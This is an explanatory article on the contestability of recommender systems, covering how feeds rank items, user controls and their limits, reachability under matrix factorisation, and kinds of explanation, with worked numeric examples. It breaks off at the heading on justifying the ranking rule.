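# Contestability of recommender systems: how users can question, steer and correct what an algorithm shows them

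## What contestability is, and how a recommender system ranks

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a person from a stock too large to browse. Such systems choose the next video on YouTube, the posts at the top of X and the songs in a Spotify mix. The company that runs the system and sets its goals is its operator. A system is contestable if the people it affects can question, steer and correct it, and get an answer when they challenge it. Researchers developed the idea of contestability mainly for automated decisions about such things as loans, job applications and welfare payments, where a person receives a verdict and may want to dispute it. A recommender system repeatedly fills a screen with items instead of giving a verdict, so it is less obvious what disputing its output would involve.

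A viewer watches a few angry political clips during an election, and weeks later her feed still shows more of them every evening, above the history lectures and friends' posts she opens the app to see. She might ask why, and the operator could reply with an explanation, which describes what caused the recommendation, or a justification, which gives reasons why it is acceptable by some stated standard. She might steer the system by telling it what she wants from now on, such as fewer of these clips and more lectures. She might correct her user profile, which is what the system has stored or inferred about her interests, if the profile wrongly includes an interest in clips her nephew watched on her tablet. Or she might lodge a challenge, which is a complaint that someone at the operator must consider and answer, and that can lead the operator to change something.

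Correcting a recommender system means claiming that it has a fact wrong, and steering it involves no such claim. A viewer who steers away from the clips may have enjoyed them in October and had enough of them by December. The two acts are easy to confuse, and *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing recommender systems that work from written descriptions of a user's tastes, lists fixing incorrect information among people's reasons for steering. The four acts can also succeed or fail separately. A button can remove the clips without explaining why she saw them, and an accurate explanation leaves the feed as it was. If she complains about one clip and wins, the operator may take it down without changing the profile that led the system to recommend it.

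### Where the idea comes from

The right to contest a decision is much older than software. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) traces it to the appeals, complaints and counterclaims that people bring in legal proceedings, and treats contesting algorithms as an extension of that right.

Tad Hirsch and colleagues made contestability a goal for the design of machine learning in their 2017 paper *Designing Contestability*. Their software assessed how psychotherapists conduct therapy. Therapists could learn from its scores, but managers could also use them as "a blunt assessment tool", and the scores might be wrong. Hirsch and colleagues therefore wanted therapists to be able to trace a score to the predictions behind it, ask questions about it and record a disagreement. They also called for trials with expert users, training, and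 monitoring once the software was in use. Therapists both use this software and are subject to its assessments. Viewers are in a similar position with a recommender system, but they have no professional standing that would oblige anyone to listen to them.

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) applied contestability to the professions, mainly to lawyers, who use predictive coding software to find relevant documents during litigation. They thought the usual remedies for opaque software, transparency and explanation, were too weak. If a model uses 500 features to place a patient in a risk group for breast cancer, the patient learns almost nothing about the reason from a list of all 500. They also objected that an approach built on explanation leaves the challenge to a separate process, such as an appeal or a procedure for exceptions, and this objection matters more for feeds.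 They wanted professionals to be able to challenge the software while using it, and wanted those challenges to shape how it performs. By that standard, users would mainly contest a feed through a button under a video, provided the button really changed the feed, and a complaints form would be the fallback. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan presented this as a research agenda and said that settled techniques did not yet exist.

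A lawyer has the training and the duty to question what software produces, but most people subject to automated decisions have neither. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) therefore separates the design problem of helping expert users engage with a system that supports their decisions from that of giving the people subject to decisions a meaningful way to challenge them. A feed's users resemble both groups, because they have controls, as experts do, but know as little about how the system works as most people subject to automated decisions.

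In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI and asked for comments. The responses show how people outside the research field understood the term. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 submissions that the government had permission to publish and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeal, redress or similar ideas. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is. Some treated it as an end in itself, others as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. They agreed more about procedure, and most described something close to an ordinary appeal. The system makes a decision, and the person learns of it and learns that she may contest it. She gets an explanation, uses it to decide whether to go ahead, and requests a review. A reviewer, preferably human, upholds the decision or makes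 a new one. None of the submissions described what the route to a review would look like. Most came from universities and companies, so they are poor evidence of what the wider public wants, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge.

The submissions in that study supported a right to contest decisions with a "significant impact" on a person, and many asked for a definition of "significant". Lyons and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, class recommendations as "low impact algorithmic decisions", the sort that a user can override by adjusting a rating or adding a tag. The study also describes a case relevant to recommender systems, in which individual appeals succeeded without changing the rule behind the decisions. Over four years, an Australian scheme now known as robo-debt compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically billed people for supposed overpayments. Some of them appealed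 to a tribunal and got their debts overturned, but the government kept the scheme going until a class action led it to concede that the scheme was unlawful.

The most systematic statement of the idea is that of Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*. They reviewed the literature from 2016 to 2021 and defined contestable systems as ones that are open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, including the period before anyone uses them. From the literature they drew five features that such a system should have:

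- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over automated decisions
- explanations of system behaviour
- a way to request human review and intervention
- tools with which affected people or third parties can scrutinise the system

Six working practices for developers go with these, including early debate with the people affected and oversight by outsiders. Three of the viewer's four acts clearly fit the list. The fourth, correcting the profile, fits less obviously under interactive control, where Alfrink and colleagues mention letting users add contextual information to the data behind a decision. They synthesized the framework from other people's proposals and left testing it for later. The framework also still follows the model of an appeal, since they write that requests for human intervention come after the fact because they respond to "discrete decisions".

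### Loans and feeds

According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), contestability research has mostly focused on how affected people get explanations, reviews and appeals, and has usually examined one system or legal instrument at a time. The most common examples are decisions about loans, hiring and benefits, and accusations of cheating.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a formal definition of contestability that depends heavily on its example, a loan application. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank wants to lend to people who repay, so by its own principles the correct decision is y. Because the bank can't know y in advance, it has a model estimate the probability of repayment from recorded features such as age and salary, and lends when the estimate exceeds a threshold τ.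 The applicant's strongest ground for contesting a refusal is that y was in fact 1. A weaker ground is that her true features, and the true probability of repayment given those features, would have put her above τ, whatever happened afterwards. Freiesleben and colleagues then name three kinds of evidence that should make the bank reconsider: equally good models disagree about her, the bank has recorded a feature wrongly, or it has overlooked a fact that overrides the rest.

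The viewer's case has no y, because whether she ought to have seen an angry clip is not a fact that emerges later, as repayment is. An operator could substitute another outcome, such as whether she would watch the clip to the end, but by that measure the system was right, because she did. She may accept that it predicted her behaviour correctly and still think it served her badly. A definition that makes a decision contestable when it is mistaken does not cover that complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues exclude it deliberately, since they challenge the decision maker's beliefs but not its aims. Of their three kinds of evidence, the one that applies best here is the wrongly recorded feature, which in her case is the nephew's viewing history.

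*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a past decision "be revoked". It contrasts this with recourse, which means telling a person what to change so that the next decision goes her way, for example that one more internship would have got her to the interview. Neither fits a feed very well. Revoking last night's ranking would do nothing for a viewer who has already seen it. Recourse would have her change her habits to suit the system, when she wants the system to treat her differently as she is.

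Each ranking is also a smaller decision than a loan refusal, which the applicant learns of by letter. A feed produces a new ranking whenever she opens the app, and no single ranking matters much. None is therefore likely to pass a test of "significant impact", even if a year of them has shaped what she knows about politics. The notice that opens the appeal procedure in the Australian submissions would have to go out many times a day. Items also compete for places in the feed, so her complaint about the clip is also a claim in favour of the lecture, whether or not she intends it.

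Because a recommender system ranks repeatedly, its users can experiment with it. Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to put a limited number of what-if questions to a model that has judged them, to see which changes would have altered the result. A lender would have to build a tool for this, whereas a viewer can already press a button, check her feed the next day, and try another button if nothing has changed. Outsiders can run the same experiment with many accounts, so there is a good deal of evidence about whether feed controls work.

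### How the ranking comes about

Operators keep many details secret, but the general design is well known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company posts, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same stages on the large news and social media services. X (2026) has since published code for its "For You" feed, and the accompanying description follows the same design.

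The first stage is retrieval. After automated moderation has removed forbidden material, the system narrows perhaps millions of items to about 500 candidates. Some come from accounts that the user follows. To find others, X uses one model to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second to do the same for every post, then picks the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. This stage is quick and rough, and an item it misses cannot appear, however well it would have scored. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a method for controlling recommendations through written requests, notes that reordering a poor pool of candidates may not give users what they asked for.

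For each candidate, the system then predicts the user's reactions. X's model uses the user's past actions, such as likes, replies and shares, to estimate the probability of fifteen actions. Most show interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or lingering on a post. Four show the opposite: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. Engineers train such models on records of past behaviour to make the predictions accurate. Nothing at this stage measures whether a reaction is good for the user or anyone else.

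It comes in, if at all, when the system combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which it orders items for one user. Carroll and colleagues give the standard form, for a user u and an item i:

score(u, i) = w₁ f₁(u, i) + w₂ f₂(u, i) + w₃ f₃(u, i) + …

Each f is one prediction, such as the probability that this user will reply to this item. Each w is a weight that sets how much that prediction counts. X gives the unwelcome reactions negative weights, so a high chance of a block lowers a post's ranking. Real formulas have more terms, some of which don't concern the user's reactions, such as a penalty for items that look like low-quality news.

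Suppose three candidates have reached this stage for the viewer: an angry clip (A), a history lecture (B) and a post from a friend (C). The system predicts three reactions, which the operator weights at 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 1 for a full viewing. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a reply (weight 10) | Chance of a full viewing (weight 1) | Ranking score |
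|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry clip | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B, history lecture | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C, friend's post | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

For A the sum is 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The order on the screen is A, C, B. The clip comes first although the viewer is less likely to like it than either of the other items, and the lecture comes last although it is the one she is most likely to watch to the end. Replies account for this order. A 4 per cent chance of a reply adds 0.40 to the clip's score, nearly half of the total, and the formula treats a reply that thanks the maker the same as one that calls him a liar.

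A weight of 10 is mild compared with one real case. When Twitter (now X) released code in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found a file of weights. By his reading, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, so one reply was worth 54 likes. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* quotes his reading but cautions that it takes the file at face value. Operators usually choose weights by A/B testing, in which they give different groups of users different versions and compare the results, and they can change the weights at any time.

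The viewer can object to the predictions and the weights for different reasons. If she hardly ever replies to political clips, the prediction of 0.04 is wrong, and a better profile would correct it. If 0.04 is accurate, her objection is to the weight of 10, which reflects how much the operator values a reply.

Filtering and reordering come after scoring, though some filters run earlier to save work. Before scoring, X drops posts that the user has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. After selecting the top posts, it removes any that are deleted, spam or violent. A filter removes a post whatever its score. If the viewer had muted the account behind clip A, the order would be C, B at any reply weight. Reordering takes account of how the items look together, which scoring them one at a time cannot do. X lowers the scores of further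 posts by an author who already has one in the list. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos may appear in any stretch of the list.

The system then learns from how the viewer responds. On X, her recent actions feed into the model's next predictions, so they can affect the feed at once, and engineers also use records of them to train later versions. Her revealed preference is what the system infers from such behaviour about what she wants, and it can easily differ from her stated preference, which is what she says she wants to see. If she watches A to the end with growing irritation, the system still records a full viewing. If that raises the predicted chance of a full viewing for the next such clip from 0.45 to 0.55, the clip's score rises from 0.90 to 1.00. A furious reply would do more to promote the clips she is trying to get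 rid of, because each extra percentage point in the predicted chance of a reply adds 0.10 to the score.

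## The comparison with driving a car

Advocates of user controls often compare a recommender system with a car. Few drivers can explain how the engine works, but they can still drive because a car has a small number of reliable controls. When a driver turns the wheel, the car responds at once and in the same way each time. A small turn has a small effect, and she can turn back if she overshoots. Instruments show her speed and remaining fuel. On this argument, users of a feed need controls whose effects are prompt, predictable, proportionate and reversible, plus a few gauges, and they can leave the ranking model to the engineers.

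Giving users this kind of control has an advantage over demanding explanations, because a viewer who can reduce the number of angry clips doesn't need a list of the factors behind them. It also requires less of operators, who could keep their code secret and still give users a say.

Published work also uses the car comparison, though usually to make a somewhat different point. Gahntz (2023), in *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations*, wants platforms to "put users in the driver's seat" with controls that work, but he pairs this with audits by outsiders. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) uses the car as its "central analogy" throughout. This Knight First Amendment Institute essay, by the computer scientist Laura Edelson, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, applies the analogy mostly to a feed's components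 and to safety. It also compares posts by how much of the feed's movement comes from the user. Posts from accounts she follows resemble a bicycle crank, which goes only as far as she pedals. Posts that those accounts have reacted to resemble an electric bicycle. Posts from strangers resemble a petrol engine, since the fuel comes from outside her and takes the feed further and faster. Half of the candidate posts for X's "For You" feed come from sources the user has not chosen.

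### Where feed controls differ from a steering wheel

Many feed controls respond slowly. *Towards a Pattern Library for Algorithmic Affordances* (Hekman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which collects controls from commercial services and research papers, describes the feedback that users get from likes, blacklists and similar controls as "delayed and indirect". X's use of recent actions shows that this delay is avoidable. The research group GroupLens also built a version of its film site MovieLens in which pressing "more popular" or "less popular" changes the list immediately (*Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*).

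Noise is harder to remove. Suppose the viewer presses "not interested" on Monday and sees two angry clips on Tuesday instead of the usual four. The button may have worked, but it is also possible that the election is over, that the makers of the clips posted less, or that the operator moved her into another group of an A/B test. A driver can tell that the wheel turned the car because very little else turns it. To tell whether the button worked, the viewer would have to repeat her experiment many times, or use a second account in exactly the same way without ever pressing the button.

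The effect of a user's action is often hard to predict because its scope is unclear. A viewer who rejects a clip may be rejecting that clip, its maker, politics or shouting, and Hekman and colleagues note that users seldom learn which of these the system has registered. In *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020) interviewed ten regular Netflix users and found that they were very unsure how its recommendations work. One participant drew the service as a many-armed monster handing out recommendations. Ngo and colleagues describe such problems with two terms from the design researcher Donald Norman. A gulf of execution exists when a user is wrong about how to do something, and a gulf of evaluation when the result differs from what she expected. A viewer who rejects a clip to see less politics faces a gulf of evaluation if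 the system drops only the clip's maker.

Ngo and colleagues hold that people need some insight into a system's reasoning in order to control it. They cite an earlier experiment in which users whose understanding improved as they went along also steered more efficiently. In *'Transparency is Meant for Control' and Vice Versa*, Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs (2022) likewise concluded from designing and evaluating news recommenders with readers that, without basic transparency, people remain unsure what their controls do. This only slightly weakens the claim that a driver can ignore the engine, because these users mostly lacked knowledge of the steering wheel, meaning the controls themselves. A service could tell them what a button affects without publishing its ranking model.

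Even with a simple ranking score, a feed may not respond in proportion to a user's adjustment. The viewer's angry clip beat her friend's post by 0.90 to 0.80 because of a 4 per cent chance of a reply. If she uses a control that cuts this chance by more than a fifth, to 3.1 per cent, the clip scores 0.81 and stays first. A small further cut, to 2.9 per cent, lowers its score to 0.79 and moves it to second. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), an interview study, some participants wanted finer control and imagined a balance that they could set to "3/4 familiar, 1/4 different". The Next Web (2022) reported that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had proposed sliders for choosing music. A slider over the mix of a whole feed would respond more smoothly than a control over single scores, because it could replace one clip in ten, then two in ten.

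Unlike a steering wheel, a feed is affected by its past settings. If the viewer mutes her favourite lecturer by mistake and restores him a fortnight later, the setting goes back to where it was, but her history now includes two weeks of other recommendations. Her reactions to some of them influence what the system shows her next.

Most feeds also lack instruments. A useful gauge would show a viewer what share of her feed went to political clips this week and how that has changed since she pressed the button. Facebook's *You and the Algorithm* (2021) acknowledged that people will be comfortable with these systems only once they can see more of how they work and then have "more informed control". Edelson, Haugen and McCoy designed "Feed Cards" for Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube, which show where each feed gets its content and what it aims for, such as novelty or active engagement.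 They liken the cards to the window sticker on a new car. Such a label helps people compare feeds, but it doesn't show a viewer how her own feed is changing.

### Watching as steering

A car does not drift left when its driver glances at a shop on that side of the road, but a feed can shift toward whatever the user lingers on, because the system learns from it. The University of Minnesota's *What Is a Recommender* describes this as a cycle in which the predictions affect the data that comes back. The user can react only to what the system shows her, so if it wrongly gives an item a low estimate and never shows it, it gets no evidence of the mistake.

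Users know that what they watch affects their recommendations. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy mention people who say they have "poisoned" their YouTube recommendations by watching a few out-of-character videos. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed forty users and found that they change how they interact to get the recommendations they want. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, 12 of 19 participants felt they had limited control. Nine manipulated their engagement to "train" the system, and four avoided interacting so that they would leave no traces.

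So people do steer with the means available, but unlike drivers, they have to act against their own preferences to do it. To keep the clips away, the viewer has to skip one that she would quite like to watch, or let a lecture run while she makes tea. If she forgets for one evening, she may undo a week of this. Her behaviour also becomes a worse guide to her interests. A separate button would let her stop pretending only if the system gave it more weight than the hours of viewing that contradict it. Carroll and colleagues observe that dissatisfied users often lack fine-grained controls.

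The operator has a second set of controls, which it can use to push chosen videos into feeds or change the ranking without telling anyone.

### Standards, inspection and liability

Car safety depends on design and regulation as well as on drivers. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy give the example of early car windows, which broke into long shards that injured or killed people. Tempered glass, which crumbles into small pieces, became compulsory only decades after the first Model T. In the early 1960s American road deaths per mile driven rose, partly because cars had become heavier and partly because manufacturers favoured interior styling that made injuries worse, such as chrome instead of fabric. Drivers could not have fixed these problems by driving better. Public pressure led Congress to pass laws, standard tests of new vehicles followed, and manufacturers began to compete on safety.

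According to Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, people outside the companies cannot yet do the equivalent of a crash test on a feed because they cannot collect meaningful data on what happens to users. Tests with automated accounts can measure what a feed shows, but not its effect on the person watching. Under Gahntz's proposals, which resemble vehicle inspection, operators would commission third-party audits and publish the findings, and independent researchers would get legal protection and access to data. Liability cases have begun to reach the courts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes in a commentary that many state attorneys general are suing technology companies over algorithms they consider defective and harmful, and that 42 states joined one suit against Meta over its design choices.

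The comparison therefore does not support the claim, sometimes made by its advocates, that users of recommender systems need only simple controls. Drivers can rely on a wheel and pedals partly because other people test the brakes.

### Whether a user can get there at all

A control can respond promptly and predictably and still be unable to bring up what a user wants. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines mathematically which items a user can reach. A user can reach an item if some permitted change to her ratings would cause the system to recommend it. The designer decides which changes are permitted. For example, the user might be able to revise her past ratings, or only to rate new items that the system offers her. The paper derives two measures from this definition. One is the percentage of unseen items that a given user can reach. The other, called availability,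 is the percentage of all items that at least one user can reach.

The answer is exact for matrix factorisation models, a large and widely used class. The system learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every user and every item. To predict how user u would rate item i, it takes the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results.

score(u, i) = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

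Here p is the user's vector and q is the item's. When the user changes her ratings, the system recalculates p but not the item vectors. The item with the highest score ranks first for her.

Take four items with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (0.1, 0.1). Their scores for three possible users are as follows.

| User's vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 |
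| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −4 | 0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −0.2 |

D never comes first, not even for the user (1, 1), whose vector points in exactly D's direction. The reason is that D is a weighted average of the others:

D = (11/30) A + (11/30) B + (8/30) C

The weights add up to 1, and the two coordinates are 11/30 − 8/30 = 0.1 each. Because the score is an inner product, D's score is the same weighted average of the other three scores for every user. An average cannot exceed the largest of its inputs, so D can at best tie for first, and only for a user at (0, 0), for whom everything scores 0.

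The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For points on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Dean and colleagues show that an item can come first for some user exactly when its vector lies outside the convex hull of the other items' vectors. The averaging argument proves that an item inside the hull can't come first. If an item lies outside the hull, a straight line can separate it from the rest, and a user whose vector points across that line towards the item will see it first. If D had been (0.6, 0.6), it would have scored 1.2 for the user (1, 1) and come ahead of A and B. The paper's main text lets the weights add up to less than 1, which in effect adds an extra item at (0, 0), but the proof in its appendix correctly requires them to add up to exactly 1.

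Real models usually add a constant to each item's score, and this constant tends to be higher for items that people generally rate well. The appendix covers this case. An item inside the hull is shut out only if its constant is no higher than the same weighted average of the other items' constants. If D has a constant of 0.5 and the others have none, D comes first for the user at (0, 0). A well-liked item inside the hull can therefore still come first, but a poorly rated one remains shut out.

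The condition shows only that some vector would put the item first. The user still has to move her own vector there by rating items. In a model with d dimensions, Dean and colleagues prove that she can reach every available item if she can change the ratings of d items whose vectors point in sufficiently different directions, and can give any number as a rating. Two ratings would be enough in the example, but a model with 256 dimensions would need 256. A car needs few controls because it can move in few ways. Real rating scales restrict the user further because they stop at five stars.

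Dean and colleagues applied this to MovieLens data with about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. In a model with 16 dimensions, about 60 per cent of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, the figure was about 99 per cent. These are lower bounds, since the test counted a film only if the system would recommend it to a user whose vector matched the film's own. The films that failed this test had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the rest. If the system never recommends them, they will collect few new ratings, and retraining may make them even harder to reach, although Dean and colleagues did not test this.

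They also looked at what 100 randomly chosen users could reach. When users could only react to five new films, they could reach more films with the small models than with the large ones, because five ratings cover a larger share of 16 dimensions than of 512. Users could reach slightly more when the five films were picked at random than when they were the five with the highest predicted ratings, so offering people what they will probably like leaves them slightly less able to change what the system recommends.

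### Chance and accuracy

Many systems choose partly at random, so that they can learn about items they would otherwise never show. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the definition to these. An item's reachability for a user becomes the highest probability of a recommendation that she can bring about by any permitted action. In the selection rule they study, the probability of item i is

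P(i) = exp(β sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the item's score, the sum runs over all candidates, and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. In the four-item example, a user can push the probability of A as close to 1 as she likes by moving far enough in A's direction. Nothing she does will raise D's above about 25 per cent, which is what a blind draw among four items would give it. Randomness lets her stumble on D without giving her any means of asking for it.

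Curmei and colleagues prove that matrix factorisation can make every item reachable without making predictions less accurate. Their construction adds one coordinate to every vector. Each user starts with 0 there, so no existing prediction changes. Each item gets whatever number makes all the item vectors equally long, which places them on the surface of a sphere, where no point is an average of the others. D becomes roughly (0.1, 0.1, 1.41), while A becomes (1, 0, 1), B (0, 1, 1) and C (−1, −1, 0). A user who gets her vector to D's new position gives D a score of 2.00 and A and B 1.51 each. To get there, she now needs at least three suitable items to rate instead of two, and must again be free to give any number. Operators' systems are far more complicated and may not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

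The choice of model also matters in practice. Curmei and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with a neighbourhood model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar items. On MovieLens data, the neighbourhood model favoured films with high average ratings. The rank correlation between a film's average rating and its average chance of being recommended was 0.95, where 1 means identical orders. The correlation was still 0.94 when they assumed that every user did as much as possible to get the film recommended. In matrix factorisation, the same assumption lowered it from 0.87 to 0.57. Users of the neighbourhood model could also change little by rating the films it was about to recommend, because those films closely resembled one another. They could change much more by revising old ratings. A service built on such a model would do better to let people edit their history than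 to ask for their reaction to the next item.

Reachability describes the best a user could do, so it doesn't measure the effort required. Dean and colleagues warn that an analysis of what is possible "may lend an appearance of fairness without substance" if the way it measures effort doesn't match how people behave. If a viewer could get a film recommended only by giving implausible ratings to 200 others, she can't reach it in practice.

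### Steering by trial

When a system's vectors are secret, the alternative is to test it by trying to steer it. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called CtrlBench-Rec, in which simulated users, run by a large language model, try to steer a recommender system by liking items it shows them. Each simulated user starts with an invented profile and a history of four to six items. Their three tasks are to find as many items as possible from a target category, to shift the recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests, and to get away from popular items. Zhou and colleagues ran the test on films from MovieLens and toys from Amazon, with five recommendation models. Two use the order of a user's past choices, two match items by their text, and one has a language model turn the user's history into search terms.

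About 26 simulated users worked on the first task, after a training stage that merged the profiles of 100. Coverage is the share of target items they found between them. After 20 rounds on the film data, it ranged from 3.7 to 27.4 per cent, depending on the model. Coverage of film noir, a category of 44 films, reached 6.8 per cent. Scarcity only partly explains this, since coverage was 6.4 per cent for romance, which had 471 films, and 19.6 per cent for war films. Zhou and colleagues suggest that romances are so varied that liking one does little to help the system choose others to offer. In a longer run, coverage levelled off near 55 per cent after 200 rounds.

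The second task went better. Simulated users with a strong interest opposed to the target made little progress at first, but reversed the profile at about the ninth round. The measure somewhat overstates how well the systems responded, because Zhou and colleagues calculated it from the items the simulated users chose, and those choices would have moved towards the target even if the recommendations had changed little. On the third task, steering worked little better than random choices, and few obscure items appeared even after 40 rounds.

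On the first task, deliberate steering found 1.2 to 1.7 times as many target films after 20 rounds as random choice did with the same number of simulated users. But 100 random choosers found more than the 26 deliberate ones on all five models. Much of the coverage therefore came from exploring with many accounts, which a single viewer can't do.

Dean and colleagues point out that sampling a closed system gives only a lower bound on what users can reach, because a better strategy might find more. The trial therefore cannot establish that 55 per cent is a strict upper limit, which is how Zhou and colleagues read the plateau. Nor do results from five research models show how YouTube or TikTok would respond. The trial does suggest how steering by likes alone might feel to a driver, with some destinations coming up quickly and nearly half not coming up at all after 200 attempts.

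## Asking why: explanations and justifications

Many services have a link labelled "why am I seeing this?", which is a faster way to learn how a feed works than trying one control after another. The explanation it gives is faithful if it names the factors that produced the recommendation. Ranking happens in several stages, so an explanation can be true of one stage but miss the stage that mattered. For example, "You follow this account" may correctly explain how a post became one of 500 candidates, but not why it came first.

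### Four kinds of answer

The most familiar answer is "because you watched", followed by a title. It draws on the user's history and on some measure of how alike two items are. In a neighbourhood model this answer can easily be faithful, because the model works from just such similarities. Matrix factorisation looks less promising, since it compresses everything a user has rated into one vector. But many such systems calculate that vector by a form of least squares, and then the score of a new item i is still a sum over the items j that she has rated:

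score(u, i) = Σⱼ rⱼ (qᵢᵀ A⁻¹ qⱼ), where A = Σⱼ qⱼqⱼᵀ + λI

Here rⱼ is her rating of item j relative to the average, and each q is an item's vector. The constant λ stops the user's vector from growing large on little evidence. Suppose λ is 1 and she rated a film at (1, 0) two points above average and another at (0, 1) one point above. Her vector is then (1, 0.5), and a new film at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. "Because you liked the first film" is a fair explanation of this score, since that film contributed 0.8 of it.

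A large neural network has no such sum to read off. Its operator can still find the item in the user's history that most resembles the recommended one and show its title as the explanation, whether or not the ranking depended on it. The user could not tell from the screen whether it did.

Another kind of explanation refers to features of the item, as in "because you like film noir". To give one, the system needs descriptions of the items and a record of which features the user has favoured. Naveed, Loepp and Ziegler (2020), in *On the Use of Feature-based Collaborative Explanations*, observe that most explanations use either other people's ratings or item features, but seldom both. A feature-based explanation is faithful if the system actually uses those features to score items.

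For systems that don't, researchers have borrowed general methods for opaque models. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them using a loan example. SHAP splits a model's output into a base value and a contribution from each feature. An applicant's risk score starts at 0.4, gains 0.3 for recent defaults and 0.2 for low income, and loses 0.1 for a stable job, which makes 0.8 and leads to a refusal. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records how the model responds, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model only for cases close to hers. SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output, but removing a feature wouldn't necessarily change the output by exactly that feature's contribution.

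A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change in the user's history that would alter the result. An example is "If you had not replied to two political clips in October, this clip would not be first." The operator finds such changes by rerunning the ranking on altered versions of the history, so the explanation can be faithful even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. The search takes a lot of computing, since a history of 100 actions contains 4,950 pairs to try. It may also find several changes that would each be enough, in which case the operator chooses which one the user sees.

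Finally, a language model can write an explanation after the system has made its choice. The explanation depends on what the operator puts in the prompt, such as a description of the item and part of the user's history. If the prompt leaves out the predictions and weights that decided the order, any mention of them in the explanation is a guess. If the prompt includes them, the model may still omit some or add others. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, lists readable explanations among the benefits of language models and hallucination, the invention of things with no basis, among the new risks. In some of the systems reviewed, the language model also does the ranking. Its explanation is still generated separately and may not match what drove the ranking.

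### Why the angry clip comes first

In the earlier example, the angry clip (A) scored 0.90, the friend's post (C) 0.80 and the history lecture (B) 0.70. Subtracting the friend's post's score from the clip's, term by term, shows why the clip ranked higher.

| Prediction | A, angry clip | C, friend's post | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like (weight 1) | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Reply (weight 10) | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
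| Full viewing (weight 1) | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Ranking score | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

A faithful explanation is that the clip ranks first because the system predicts a 4 per cent chance that the viewer will reply to it. If that chance fell below 3 per cent, her friend's post would rank first.

Tajouri and colleagues call an answer to "why this rather than that?" contrastive. The largest part of the clip's score is the 0.45 for a full viewing, so an operator could truthfully tell the viewer that she sees the clip because she is likely to watch it to the end. But she is about as likely to watch the other two to the end, so without a comparison this answer explains little about the order. It would also suggest a poor remedy. For her friend's post to come first, her predicted chance of watching the clip to the end would have to fall by more than ten percentage points, whereas a fall of just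 over one point in her predicted chance of replying would be enough.

She can't set either probability directly, so an answer based on her own actions would be more useful. Suppose the operator reruns the ranking without her two October replies and the chance of a reply is now 2.5 per cent. The clip then scores 0.75, and she knows which of her actions made the difference.

This explanation leaves the weight of 10 unexplained. With a reply weight of w, the clip scores 0.50 + 0.04w and the friend's post scores 0.60 + 0.02w, so the friend's post ranks higher whenever w is below 5. The viewer's history cannot change w, so she may ask why a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The operator could answer by describing how it chose the weight, for example through an A/B test in which 10 did better than 5. If she then asks what standard the operator used to judge "better", and why that standard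 is the right one, she is asking for a justification.

### Justifying the rule

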